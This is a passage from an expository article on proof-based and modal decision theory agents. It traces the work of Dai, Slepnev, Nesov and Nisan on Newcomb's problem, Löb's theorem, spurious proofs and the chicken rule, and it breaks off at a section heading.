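# Proof-based and modal decision theory agents

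## Agents that are part of the program they reason about

Decision theory studies what makes one choice better than another. The textbook version represents a choice as a table with a row for each available act, a column for each way the world might be, and a payoff in every cell. The table doesn't depend on how the chooser thinks. This works for a choice like whether to carry an umbrella, but it fails when the world contains something that copies, runs or predicts the chooser, because the payoff then depends partly on how the chooser decides.

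A proof-based agent is a program that makes choices inside a larger program, its world. It has the world's full source code, including its own, and searches for formal proofs of statements such as "if I take this action, the payoff is 1,000". It then takes the action with the best payoff it could prove. A modal agent is an idealized version whose choices can be written in provability logic (a formal system for reasoning about what can be proved) and worked out exactly. Both are attempts to define a correct choice for a reasoner that is part of what it reasons about, and nobody proposes to run them on practical problems.

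Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asked how a decision algorithm S should choose its output, from the position of S itself. S has its own source code and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must output a string Y. "Run S" doesn't answer the question, because the question is what S should be. Dai suggested treating the physical universe as a program that calls S as a subroutine, and choosing the output that makes this larger program run in the most desirable way.

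A year later Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, reduced the setting to two functions with no randomness and no missing information. The universe program, U(), returns a payoff, and the agent program, A(), returns an action. U() calls A(), and A() can read the source code of both. The task is to write an A() that makes U() return as much as possible, for many different U() and without knowing beforehand which one will call it.

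### Newcomb's problem as a program

The standard test case, Newcomb's problem, predates this research. As Wolpert and Benford (2010) state it in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, a person may take the contents of one closed box, or of that box and a second one. Before the person chooses, a prediction algorithm deduces the choice and fills the boxes accordingly. In the usual version, the second box always holds 1,000. The first holds 1,000,000 if the algorithm predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

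The problem can be written as the universe program below, where action 1 means taking the one box and action 2 means taking both. It matches the program in Slepnev's later post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, except for the variable names.

```
def U():
    prediction = A()
    large_box = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    small_box = 1000
    choice = A()
    if choice == 1:
        return large_box
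    else:
        return large_box + small_box
```

The program calls A() twice, once to predict and once to choose. A() takes no input and uses no randomness, so both calls return the same number. Only two of the four combinations of prediction and choice can therefore occur. U() returns 1,000,000 if A() returns 1, and 1,000 if A() returns 2. The other two payoffs, 1,001,000 and 0, would require the two calls to return different numbers.

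Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that decision problems involving a predictor need only a partial ability to predict, such as programmers might have over a system they wrote. They were answering the common objection that nobody meets a perfect predictor. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray) against programmers who predict the agent with 90% accuracy. Proof-based agents still mostly face problems with perfect prediction, because a proof establishes its conclusion with certainty.

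### Two recommendations

Causal decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein call the academic standard, recommends taking both boxes. It judges an act only by what the act brings about. In its usual formal version, one draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts every arrow leading into the agent's act, sets the act, and reads off the results downstream. The choice doesn't affect the content of the large box, so the probability p that it holds the million is the same for either act. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever p is. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a 2009 LessWrong post, locates the error in cutting the arrows, because this separates the act from the source code that produced it, which is also what the predictor examined.

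Defenders of taking both boxes know that they end up poorer. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) discusses a variant with transparent boxes and grants that almost all who take one box leave with a million, while most who take both leave with 1,000. He still calls the second group rational, because taking both is sure to yield 1,000 more in the situation each person faces. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational people, and a theory of rational choice need not make its followers rich.

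Part of this disagreement is over whether to evaluate programs or individual choices. Soares and Fallenstein point out that causal decision theory gives different advice depending on when the agent applies it. Under the theory, someone about to be copied and set to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy should first reprogram themselves to cooperate, but once the copy exists, they should defect. The literature on proof-based agents takes the programmer's standpoint throughout, where the question is what code to write for A() and the score is whatever U() returns. A reader who sides with Schwarz can accept that as a question about programs but deny that it settles what a rational person does at the moment of choice.

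Dai's proposal, which others came to call updateless decision theory (UDT), takes one box. It combines two ideas. The first is that the agent chooses between policies, which are mappings from observations to actions. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one whose policy is best according to the beliefs held before any observation. Dai's example is a coin-toss game in which the agent starts with 100. On heads, a reliable predictor asks it to hand over the 100. On tails, the predictor pays it 10,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying has an expected final balance of 5,050 (nothing on heads, 10,100 on tails), compared with 100 for the policy of refusing, so UDT pays.

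Dai's first version chose each action separately and could fail to coordinate with itself, so he amended it to choose the whole policy at once. The reference page gives the example of an agent that sees one side of a coin and picks $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other side picks a different amount. If the agent chooses each action separately, it can settle on $10 because it expects the simulation to pick $10. It takes $20 if it chooses one policy for both sides of the coin.

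The second idea is that the agent chooses the output of an algorithm, and that choice determines the output wherever the algorithm or anything equivalent to it runs. In Newcomb's problem, this means that both calls to A() return the same action. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Slepnev told readers to think of themselves as all their copies at once. Newcomb's problem gives the agent nothing to observe, so a policy there is just an action, and only this second idea matters.

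Dai's proposal leaves a central step unspecified. To compare outputs, the algorithm has to know what follows from each of them, but Dai simply assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about the consequences. Proof search is one way to work out those consequences.

### Why the agent does not simply run the universe

An agent that has the source code of U() cannot choose an action by running it. U() starts by calling A(), so if A() started by running U(), the two would call each other forever. Even if the run finished, it would show only the payoff of the action the agent actually takes, and the agent needs to compare that with the payoffs of the actions it does not take.

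A second plan, which gets further, is for the agent to replace every call to A() in the text of U() with the constant 1 and run the result, do the same with the constant 2, and choose the better. On the program above, this gives 1,000,000 for 1 and 1,000 for 2. A reader suggested this plan to Slepnev and asked what his proof-searching agent added when the calls are visible, and he conceded that it added "not much". Proof search helps when the calls are hidden. Suppose the predictor runs another program B(), written in a different style or language, that provably returns the same value as A(). Substitution replaces the visible call but leaves B() in place. If B() works as the agent does, running it starts the regress again. If B() uses a shortcut, the agent treats its answer as fixed and repeats the causal theorist's mistake. Dai had already listed such cases under logical consequences, including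 a program that returns only the first bit of the agent's output.

Proofs avoid both obstacles. To show that "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000", one assumes that A() returns 1 and follows the code of U(). The prediction is then 1, so the large box holds 1,000,000. The choice is also 1, so U() returns the content of that box. This requires neither running A() nor inspecting its code. If the predictor uses B() instead, a longer proof can first show that A() and B() return the same value, then proceed as before. Soares and Fallenstein stress that an agent that searches through all proofs needs no separate procedure for locating itself in the world, because finding a proof of the right conditional already accomplishes this. In causal decision theory, by contrast, someone must first mark a node in the graph as "the agent's act".

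A() cannot contain a complete copy of its own source code alongside other code, but it can contain a recipe for rebuilding that source code. This technique is called quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It starts with a program that has a gap in it, and the gap is filled with the quoted text of the gapped program. The finished program can then rebuild its own text exactly by taking the quoted string and inserting a quoted copy of it where the gap was. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* invokes Kleene's second recursion theorem for this purpose. By this theorem, for any program that takes a source text as input, there is another that behaves the same way with its own source text in that place. So A() can hold a description of U() that includes A().

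### What a proof is, and what Peano arithmetic cannot prove

The agent searches for proofs in a fixed theory, usually Peano arithmetic (PA). PA's axioms describe zero, the step from one number to the next, addition and multiplication, and include the principle of induction. PA can also express facts about programs, because any text can be coded as a number, and so can the run of a program. "A() returns 1" then becomes a statement about numbers. If a program halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does, because the finished run can be written out and checked line by line.

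A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A computer can check whether a given list is a proof, so it can find a proof of any provable statement by checking all possible lists in order. But when a statement has no proof, the computer cannot in general find that out.

Proofs are texts too, so PA can express the statement that X has a proof in PA. This statement is usually written □X. If ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent.

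A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Every sound theory is consistent, because contradictions are false, but some consistent theories are unsound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore gives a consistent theory, even though the axiom is false.

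An outside observer who trusts PA can often work out what a proof-searching agent will do by arguing that PA contains no proof that would mislead the agent. The agent, reasoning inside PA, cannot complete that argument because it assumes that PA is consistent. In the comments under Slepnev's 2010 post, a reader works through this puzzle, asking why the agent cannot use the proof that it will take one box to conclude that it will not take both, and so undermine its own reasoning. The agent cannot do this because the proof needs a premise that the agent does not have.

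### Löb's theorem

Someone who believes that PA is sound believes, for every statement X, that if X is provable in PA then X is true, which is written □X → X. Martin Löb showed in the 1950s that PA can prove this conditional only for statements X that it can also prove. This is the most important fact about PA for this subject.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* derives the theorem from three properties of the box. First, if PA proves X, it also proves □X. Second, PA proves that □(X → Y) and □X together imply □Y. Third, PA proves □X → □□X, meaning that whatever is provable is provably provable. The derivation also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what quining does for programs. For any property that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to "B has this property". Suppose PA proves □X → X.

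1. Use the diagonal lemma to obtain a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to □B → X. In words, B amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then X".
2. PA proves that B implies (□B → X). By the first two properties, PA proves that □B implies (□□B → □X).
3. By the third property □B implies □□B, so PA proves □B → □X.
4. With the assumption □X → X, this gives □B → X.
5. But □B → X is equivalent to B, so PA has just proved B. It therefore proves □B as well, and step 4 then yields X.

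Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where X is ⊥. "PA is consistent" is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥.

Löb's theorem applies to agents through self-reference. Suppose A() searches all proofs in PA in order, without limit, for a proof of "A() = 2", and returns 2, meaning it takes both boxes, as soon as it finds one. Löb's theorem shows that the search succeeds, although the code alone seems equally consistent with no proof existing and the search running forever. If a proof of "A() = 2" exists, the search will reach it and A() will return 2. PA can verify this from the code, so it proves □(A() = 2) → A() = 2. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A() = 2, so the agent finds the proof, takes both boxes and gets 1,000.

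The agent took both boxes because it is programmed to do so if it finds a proof that it will, whatever the boxes contain. The same reasoning would work for any other action. The proof-based agents in real proposals look for proofs of conditionals about payoffs, not for proofs of what they will do, at least not in order to obey them. The same mechanism can still affect these agents through the conditionals, and it can help them as well as harm them.

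### "If I did otherwise"

The conditionals pose a difficulty even before any theorem about provability is considered. A() is deterministic, so it returns only one value. If that value is 2, it is unclear what "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" means.

In PA, as in ordinary logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If P is false, the conditional is true whatever Q is. So when the agent returns 2, the conditionals "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000", "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 1 then U() = 42" are all true. PA proves all three, since it proves A() = 2 and hence A() ≠ 1. The first seems to reflect how the boxes get their contents and the others seem arbitrary, but ordinary logic does not distinguish them.

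In a minimal example from Soares and Fallenstein, an environment gives a payoff of 3 for the action High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and the "agent" is a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med. PA therefore also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3, although the environment's code gives 2 for Med.

Requiring statements to be true does not help either. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post showed this with a universe where the payoff is 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. Suppose an adviser tells the agent that if it takes action 1 it will get 1, and if it takes action 2 it will get 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it could have had. Both pieces of advice were true, the second because it describes what happened and the first because its "if" part is false. Slepnev replied that the difference between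 truth and provability seems to be central to decision theory. An agent has to rely on what it can prove before the decision, because afterwards all conditionals about the actions it did not take are true.

Other decision theories face a form of the same problem. Evidential decision theory rates an act by its expected payoff given that the agent performs it. In a deterministic world described accurately enough, the acts an agent does not perform have probability zero, so probabilities conditional on them are undefined. Soares and Fallenstein consider adding a little uncertainty and find that it brings in irrelevant evidence. In their example, an agent almost always picks the worse act and picks the better one only when cosmic rays disturb its hardware. Given that it picks the better act, its hardware has probably been damaged and it ought to pay for a reset. Causal decision theory avoids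 the problem by altering the graph by hand, but it then treats the two calls in Newcomb's problem as independent.

Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible a counterpossible. Some counterpossibles seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein give the example that if P equalled NP (meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve), much of the cryptography on the internet would fail. This would presumably still sound right after a proof that P does not equal NP. In formal logic, however, anything follows from a refuted premise. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that would work for a decision theory.

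A proof-based agent uses only the conditionals of ordinary logic, and how well it does depends on which of them it can prove before it chooses an action. If it finds a proof of "if I take one box, I get nothing" and this conditional is true only because the agent will not take one box, it may take both boxes because of that proof, which makes "I take one box" false. Such a proof is called spurious.

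## The first agents: proof search with a length limit

Slepnev's 2010 agent, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, goes through every PA proof of up to N symbols, where the programmer sets N in the code. Whenever a proof establishes a statement of the form "A() = a implies U() = u", the agent records the pair (a, u). After checking all the proofs, it returns the recorded action with the highest payoff.

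```
def A():
    best_action, best_payoff = 1, -infinity
    for proof in all_proofs_up_to_length(N):
        if proof shows "A() = a implies U() = u" and u > best_payoff:
            best_action, best_payoff = a, u
    return best_action
```

This program always halts, because there are finitely many proofs to check and A() never runs itself or U(). If it finds no proof of the right form, it takes a default action, which is 1 here. Slepnev suggested zero or a random choice as the default. Anyone could write the program in an ordinary programming language, but the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with N, and Slepnev called the program completely impractical.

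### Why it takes one box

On Newcomb's problem, the agent quickly finds the two conditionals that follow from the text of U(): taking one box yields 1,000,000, and taking both yields 1,000. But it might also find others. Every conditional about the action not taken is true, and nothing obvious prevents a proof that taking both boxes yields 5,000,000.

Slepnev answers that the winning entry must be correct, because the agent makes its "if" part true. Let a be the action in that entry and u its payoff.

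1. The agent halts and returns a, so PA proves "A() = a".
2. PA also proves "A() = a implies U() = u", since that is the entry on the list. So PA proves U() = u.
3. U() halts too, so PA proves the value that U() really returns. If this value were not u, PA would be inconsistent.

So if PA is consistent, the agent receives exactly the payoff in the winning entry. In Newcomb's problem the list contains an entry for 1,000,000, so the winning payoff is at least that. U() returns either 1,000,000 or 1,000, so the winning payoff is 1,000,000 and the agent takes one box. The entry that pairs both boxes with 5,000,000 cannot be on the list, because it would win, the agent would take both boxes, and U() would return 1,000 instead of 5,000,000.

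This argument requires PA to be consistent and N to be large enough for the proof about the million. For the agent to work in general, U() must also depend on A() only through the value A() returns. When a reader questioned this condition, Slepnev replied that no agent can do well in every U() that inspects source code or counts processor cycles, because such a U() can recognize that agent's code and penalize it.

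The guarantee covers only the action the agent takes. A commenter described an agent that proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 5" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000". It returns 2 and receives 1,000, as guaranteed. But the argument doesn't show that the agent would have received 5 if it had returned 1, and the commenter doubted that this claim has any clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found the first theorem.

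### Controlling a program that takes no input

Slepnev credited the idea behind his agent to Vladimir Nesov, who set it out soon afterwards in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). In an ordinary control problem, such as setting a thermostat, the outcome depends on some variable, and the controller looks for the variable's best value. U() has no such variable, because its code completely determines its output. The calls to A() are not variables either, because A() also takes no input and each call can be replaced with its code.

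Nesov thought it was a mistake to restore the variable by hand. If a function U(action) uses the agent's action as the choice of boxes but leaves the prediction to the equivalent program B(), it can lead the agent to hold the prediction fixed. Nesov proposed plugging A() into the function, discarding the record of where it was inserted, and having the agent work out from the resulting program how the payoff depends on its decision. The agent then finds the dependence through B() in the same way as the dependence through the call to A().

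Nesov argued that an agent can control the output of U() even though that output is already determined. The agent usually cannot infer the output directly, but it can make statements about its own decision true without first proving them. If it has proved that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000, then returning 1 settles the payoff as well as the action. Nesov called this ambient control, because the agent acts on its world from wherever the world depends on its decision, rather than from one location marked in advance.

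He called a statement about payoffs a "moral argument" if proving it justifies the agent in taking a particular action. In Newcomb's problem, the moral argument for one box combines "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000" with "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000". The implication about the action the agent doesn't take has a false "if" part, so it is true whatever U() returns. Only the implication about the chosen action gives information about U(), and the agent's choice determines which one that is.

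Proving a moral argument for action 1 differs from proving A() = 1. A reader of Slepnev's post tried to merge the two by adding the agent's rule of choice to its theory, as an axiom that the agent does not take an action if another provides more. On Newcomb's problem, this axiom immediately yields A() ≠ 2. But A() ≠ 2 implies every conditional that starts with "if A() = 2", including one in which the agent gets 1,000,000,000. This is more than the 1,000,000 from action 1, so the axiom also yields A() ≠ 1, and the theory is inconsistent. The rule therefore has to be in the agent's program, where it determines what the agent does with proofs, and not among the axioms the agent reasons from.

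In *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010), Nesov extended the account beyond programs. The payoff can be any quantity that a set of axioms defines, and he called this definition the agent's preference. The agent starts with separate definitions of its action and of the payoff, and must find the function that connects them. This search also produces an imaginary world for each action that occurs in a moral argument, so nobody has to supply worlds in which the agent acts differently or say how good they are.

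### What is provable and what the agent proves

PA proves which action the agent takes, but the agent's own search does not find a proof of this. The obvious proof writes out the agent's entire run, which includes checking every proof up to length N, so it is far longer than N.

Nesov showed that the agent can prove its own action only with a proof that nearly reaches the length limit. Suppose it proved A() = 2 with more room left. In a few more steps it could prove that A() = 1 implies a payoff of 100,000, or any other amount, because PA would already have refuted A() = 1. One of those amounts would beat every other entry, so the agent would return 1. PA would then have proved something false about a finished run, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

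By the same reasoning, each action appears in the list with a single payoff, except for proofs close to the limit. If the agent proved both that A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000 and that A() = 2 implies U() = 2,000, it could refute A() = 2, prove that A() = 2 implies a huge payoff, and then take that action, contradicting the refutation. The list seems to describe several possible worlds although only one is possible, and this is the sense of "could" in Slepnev's title. A deterministic program with complete information about itself still compares alternatives, because it cannot find out in time which of them are impossible.

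This ignorance becomes a problem when the agent faces another agent like itself. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies with equal payoffs, the agent only has to prove that both calls return the same value, and then it cooperates. Slepnev thought that making the payoffs slightly unequal "breaks everything". The players then solve different problems, so each has to predict what the other will do. To prove that Alice will cooperate, Bob has to show that she finds proofs of "if I cooperate, I get 5" and "if I defect, I get 2", and also that she finds no proof of "if I defect, I get 42". Slepnev said in the comments that this amounts to assuming that the proof checker is consistent, which PA cannot prove. Bob could go through every proof that Alice examines, but if her length limit is about as large as his, writing this out would exceed his limit.

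### Why not drop the limit?

N is arbitrary, as the 5-and-10 problem makes clear. An agent can take 5 dollars (action 1) or 10 dollars (action 2).

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

Any reasonable N gives the right answer here. But if U runs a long computation, with no shortcut, just before the line that returns 10, a proof that A() = 2 implies U() = 10 has to follow that computation to its end. If the proof is longer than N, the agent's list contains only the entry for 5 dollars, so it takes the 5. It still receives what it expected, but with a larger N it would have received 10. For any N, a long enough computation causes this.

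In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev called the limit a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the universe program. A programmer with a finite computer would accept such a constant, but it is a worse flaw in an attempt to define the correct choice, because the answer then depends on a number unrelated to the decision.

Without a limit, the agent never reaches the end of its list, so it needs another rule for when to stop. Suppose it stops as soon as it has one payoff for each action. It proves that A() = 1 implies U() = 5, and then that A() = 2 implies U() = 0. It stops and takes 5 dollars when it could have had 10, because the second proof is spurious. The same proof would not have harmed the 2010 agent, which would have gone on to find the entry for 10 dollars.

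### A proof that makes itself true

Whether an agent ever finds such a proof seems to depend on the order of its search. Benja Fallenstein first raised the problem, and Nesov and another LessWrong contributor, orthonormal, asked for a precise example. Slepnev gave one under his forum name, cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His example uses the 5-and-10 problem as the universe. Instead of doing all of its own searching, the agent checks a proof supplied by a separate program, Q(). If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides another way.

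The agent accepts the proof as showing that action 1 is best only if the proof establishes the statement X, "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 5, and if it does not, the payoff is at most 5." X looks false because the code gives a payoff of 10 for the other action. Q() looks through all proofs in order for a proof of X only, and returns it if it finds one.

1. Suppose X has a proof. Then Q() finds it, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and U() returns 5.
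2. In that case X is true. Its first half describes what happened, and its second half has a false "if" part.
3. PA can follow steps 1 and 2 from the source code, so PA proves □X → X.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

So the proof exists, Q() finds it, and the agent takes 5 dollars when it could have had 10. Every step is valid, and X is true only because the agent acted on the proof of X.

Nesov commented on the post that Q() is dangerous because it is selective. An ordinary search accepts the first proof it finds, including a genuine one, whereas Q() skips genuine arguments until it reaches the one it is searching for, and the agent then acts on it. Checking that each proof is valid doesn't prevent this, since a valid proof can lead such an agent to a bad action.

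Slepnev was more worried that this could happen by accident. Action 2 returns 10 dollars only after a long computation, which lengthens the genuine proof that action 2 is best but hardly affects the spurious proof for action 1, since that proof doesn't need to include the computation. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could therefore reach the spurious proof first. If the slow branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the correct action for a bad reason.

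Slepnev had no proof that an ordinary search would go wrong in this way. Orthonormal asked whether one could write a universe that makes a particular spurious proof come first for an agent that takes proofs in order of length, and Slepnev did not know. Another commenter tried several constructions, but Slepnev found gaps in them. The recurring obstacle was the step from "X is provable" to "X". This step is easy for Q(), because Q() looks only for a proof of X. An ordinary searcher might find a proof of some other statement first and act on that, and PA can rule this out only with something like an assumption of its own consistency.

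### Attempts to filter out spurious proofs

The agent could ignore spurious proofs if it had a test to tell them apart from genuine ones. A commenter on the halting oracle post proposed comparing proof lengths. A conditional "if P then Q" would count as spurious if PA has a proof of "not P", or of Q, that is shorter than any proof of the conditional. In the 5-and-10 problem, the shortest proof that taking the 10 pays 0 presumably starts by proving that the agent won't take the 10, so the test rejects it. Proving that taking the 10 pays 10 requires only reading the code of U(), so the test accepts it.

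Slepnev objected that one can alter the proof system to make chosen proofs longer. Two systems can have the same theorems but very different proof lengths, for example if one requires pages of padding around certain steps. By choosing where the padding goes, someone could make the filter fall into a trap like Q(). Any guarantee that the filtered agent behaves well would have to depend on the exact order in which it finds proofs, and Slepnev knew no way to reason formally about that. The slow branch in the 5-and-10 problem shows that proof lengths can also shift easily without any change to the proof system.

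Scott Garrabrant later proposed an informal conjecture that would have justified some of these conditionals by comparing the lengths of proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe and an agent for which PA proves "if P then Q" and has no proof of "if P then not Q", so the comparison favours Q as strongly as it can. Yet Q is not, intuitively, what would follow from P. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* turned the lengths into a kind of probability, but its author later added that a further counterexample defeats this version too.

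The commenter who proposed comparing lengths also suggested trusting any conditional that PA can prove without using the code of A(). Both conditionals in Newcomb's problem pass this test. But the commenter suspected that some genuine conditionals might fail it. The predictor B() is an example, because the agent has to examine its own code to learn that B() agrees with A().

Others proposed a small probability p that the agent acts at random, so that every action is possible and the agent can use conditional probabilities. Slepnev objected that this doesn't work whether the calls to A() have separate random sources or share one. Suppose each call to A() in Newcomb's problem has its own source, and the agent otherwise takes both boxes. A random act picks one box half the time, so the prediction is "one box" with probability p/2 whatever the choosing call does. Taking one box is then worth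 1,000,000 × p/2 on average, and taking both is worth 1,000 more, as a causal decision theorist would calculate. If the calls share a source, the agent does see that their actions are correlated, but only because whoever wrote the problem has told it where its copies are, which it was supposed to find out itself.

Slepnev and Nesov changed the agent instead of continuing to sort good proofs from bad ones. They replaced the limit on proof length with an oracle and added the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action it can prove it will not take.

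## Unlimited proof search and the rule against predicting oneself

Slepnev presented the changed agent at the end of 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Its agent and universe programs can both consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a given program ever stops. The agent uses the oracle only to learn whether a formal theory S, such as PA, proves a given statement, by checking whether a program that searches all proofs in S for that statement would ever stop. The oracle answers immediately, however long the proof is, and even when there is no proof.

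```
def A():
    for a in actions:
        if S proves "A() != a":
            return a
    for a in actions:
        find a payoff u such that S proves "A() = a implies U() = u"
        if there is none: give up
    return the action with the highest u
```

The first loop is the chicken rule, which Slepnev called playing chicken with the universe. If S proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes it, which makes the theorem false. The second loop finds a payoff for each action, and the last line picks the action with the best payoff.

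Slepnev credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself, and Nesov explained its history in the comments. Nesov had stated the rule explicitly that April, in a mailing-list discussion of agents without oracles: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". A few days before the post, Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much better result there. Slepnev confirmed this account.

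### Why it takes one box

Assume that S is sound. The proof that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem then has three steps.

1. S proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000". Both follow from the text of U() alone.
2. S proves neither A() ≠ 1 nor A() ≠ 2. If it did, the first loop would return an action that S had proved the agent would not take, so S would have proved something false.
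3. S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved "A() = 1 implies U() = 42". U() can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would also prove A() ≠ 1, which step 2 excludes.

The second loop therefore finds exactly one payoff for each action, the one that follows from the code of U(). The agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box.

The order of the search no longer matters, because there is only one payoff to find for each action. The length of the proofs doesn't matter either, so a long computation before the 10-dollar payoff in the 5-and-10 problem has no effect. The guarantee covers every action, while that of Slepnev's 2010 agent covered only the action taken. For example, S proves that taking both boxes would yield 1,000 and proves no other payoff for it, although the agent never takes both boxes.

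The same proof works for any universe program that S can prove equivalent to U(), and also applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents with identical payoffs.

### What S cannot prove about the agent

Slepnev first wrote that a violation of step 2 would make S inconsistent. A commenter pointed out that it would only make S unsound, and he corrected the post. S would be inconsistent if it proved both A() ≠ 1 and A() = 1, but S might not prove A() = 1 even if the agent returns 1. PA can prove the result of any ordinary program that finishes, but it might not be able to prove the result of a run that consults the oracle. The oracle may have answered that no proof of some statement exists, and no finite list of checks can confirm that.

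This is also why S cannot prove step 3. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a proof that S fails to prove some statement is also a proof that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

S cannot prove that the agent takes one box either. If S proved A() = 1, it would also prove A() ≠ 2, the first loop would return 2, and the theorem would be false. The three-step proof that the agent takes one box is in a different theory from the one the agent uses. This answers several commenters who wondered how anyone could know what the agent does, and one who argued that any theory able to show that it takes one box must be unsound. If S is PA, the proof can be carried out in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. The agent could use ZFC as its S, but the proof would then have to assume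 that ZFC is sound.

Another commenter suspected that the oracle itself was contradictory. Suppose an agent returns action b if S proves that it will return a, and returns a otherwise. This agent does not make the oracle give a wrong answer, because the oracle reports only whether S has a proof, not what the agent will do. If S is sound, it has no proof that the agent returns a, so the oracle correctly answers no and the agent returns a. That the agent returns a is then one of many true statements that S does not prove. The definition of the oracle is not circular either, because it does not have to refer to programs that use the oracle. The agent asks only about an ordinary program that searches for proofs. The statements in those proofs mention the oracle, but Slepnev thought that S needed very few assumptions about it, perhaps only that it always gives the same answer to the same question.

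Slepnev described the result as a notion of optimality relative to S, in the sense that if S proves some action is optimal, the agent takes it. The universe is still deterministic, but S cannot prove which action the agent takes. For the 2010 agent, such a proof existed but was too long to find.

Since S refutes neither action, adding either "A() = 1" or "A() = 2" to S as an axiom gives a consistent theory. Each theory describes a world in which the agent takes that action, though only one of these worlds is real. A commenter was at first impressed by this general way to construct "what if" worlds, but then found it less interesting, since one could get the same worlds by replacing the agent everywhere with an equivalent program that S can't analyze. That replacement requires knowing every place where the agent occurs in the universe, and finding those places was the original problem.

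### Weaker assumptions

The chicken rule doesn't need the full soundness of S. Nisan's *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012) restates the model with formulas of PA in place of programs with an oracle. Each formula refers to itself through Gödel's diagonal lemma and generally defines an agent that no computer can run. Nisan's agent has two actions, C and D. The argument below shows what is needed to guarantee that such an agent never uses the chicken rule. Suppose it first checks whether PA refutes one action, a, and then whether PA refutes the other, b.

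1. If PA proves A ≠ a, it also proves □(A ≠ a). By the agent's definition, PA then proves A = a, so PA is inconsistent.
2. If PA proves A ≠ b, it also proves □(A ≠ b). By the agent's definition, the agent then takes b unless the check on a has already made it take a. PA has proved that it doesn't take b, so PA proves □(A ≠ a). Step 1 can itself be carried out in PA, so PA proves □⊥, its own inconsistency.

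The agent therefore never uses the rule if PA does not prove its own inconsistency, or equivalently, if PA+1 (PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent) is consistent. A commenter on Slepnev's post reached the same condition. Each further action requires one more such step, so three actions require the consistency of PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent.

Nisan's agent also has no limit on its proof search. It takes C if PA proves exact payoffs for both actions and the payoff for C is higher, and otherwise takes D. Nisan proved that two of these agents cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. This is not immediate, because each agent receives a number identifying which player it is, so PA has to prove that the two calls return the same action.

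Under this definition, the agent takes C if there is a proof that C is better, and otherwise takes D. Because the definition treats the two actions differently, Nisan had to consider separately the game in which D is the cooperative action, and at first could only conjecture that both agents would cooperate there too. The hard part was showing that PA has no misleading proof in favour of C. Nisan later proved the conjecture in the comments. Nisan's first proof for the ordinary game used Löb's theorem, but Slepnev suggested that the theorem wasn't needed, and Nisan found a proof without it.

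The rule can work without an oracle. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) assumes that the programmer knows a length L within which the genuine payoffs have proofs. Before choosing, the agent checks all proofs up to slightly more than 2L and takes any action that one of them shows it won't take. If a wrong payoff for some action had a proof no longer than L, combining that proof with the proof of the genuine payoff would show, within the checked length, that the agent doesn't take the action. The agent would then take it, and S would have proved something false about a run that finished. A search up to L therefore finds only the genuine payoffs. This gives the same guarantee as the oracle, but the programmer has to choose a constant again.

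### Is the rule necessary?

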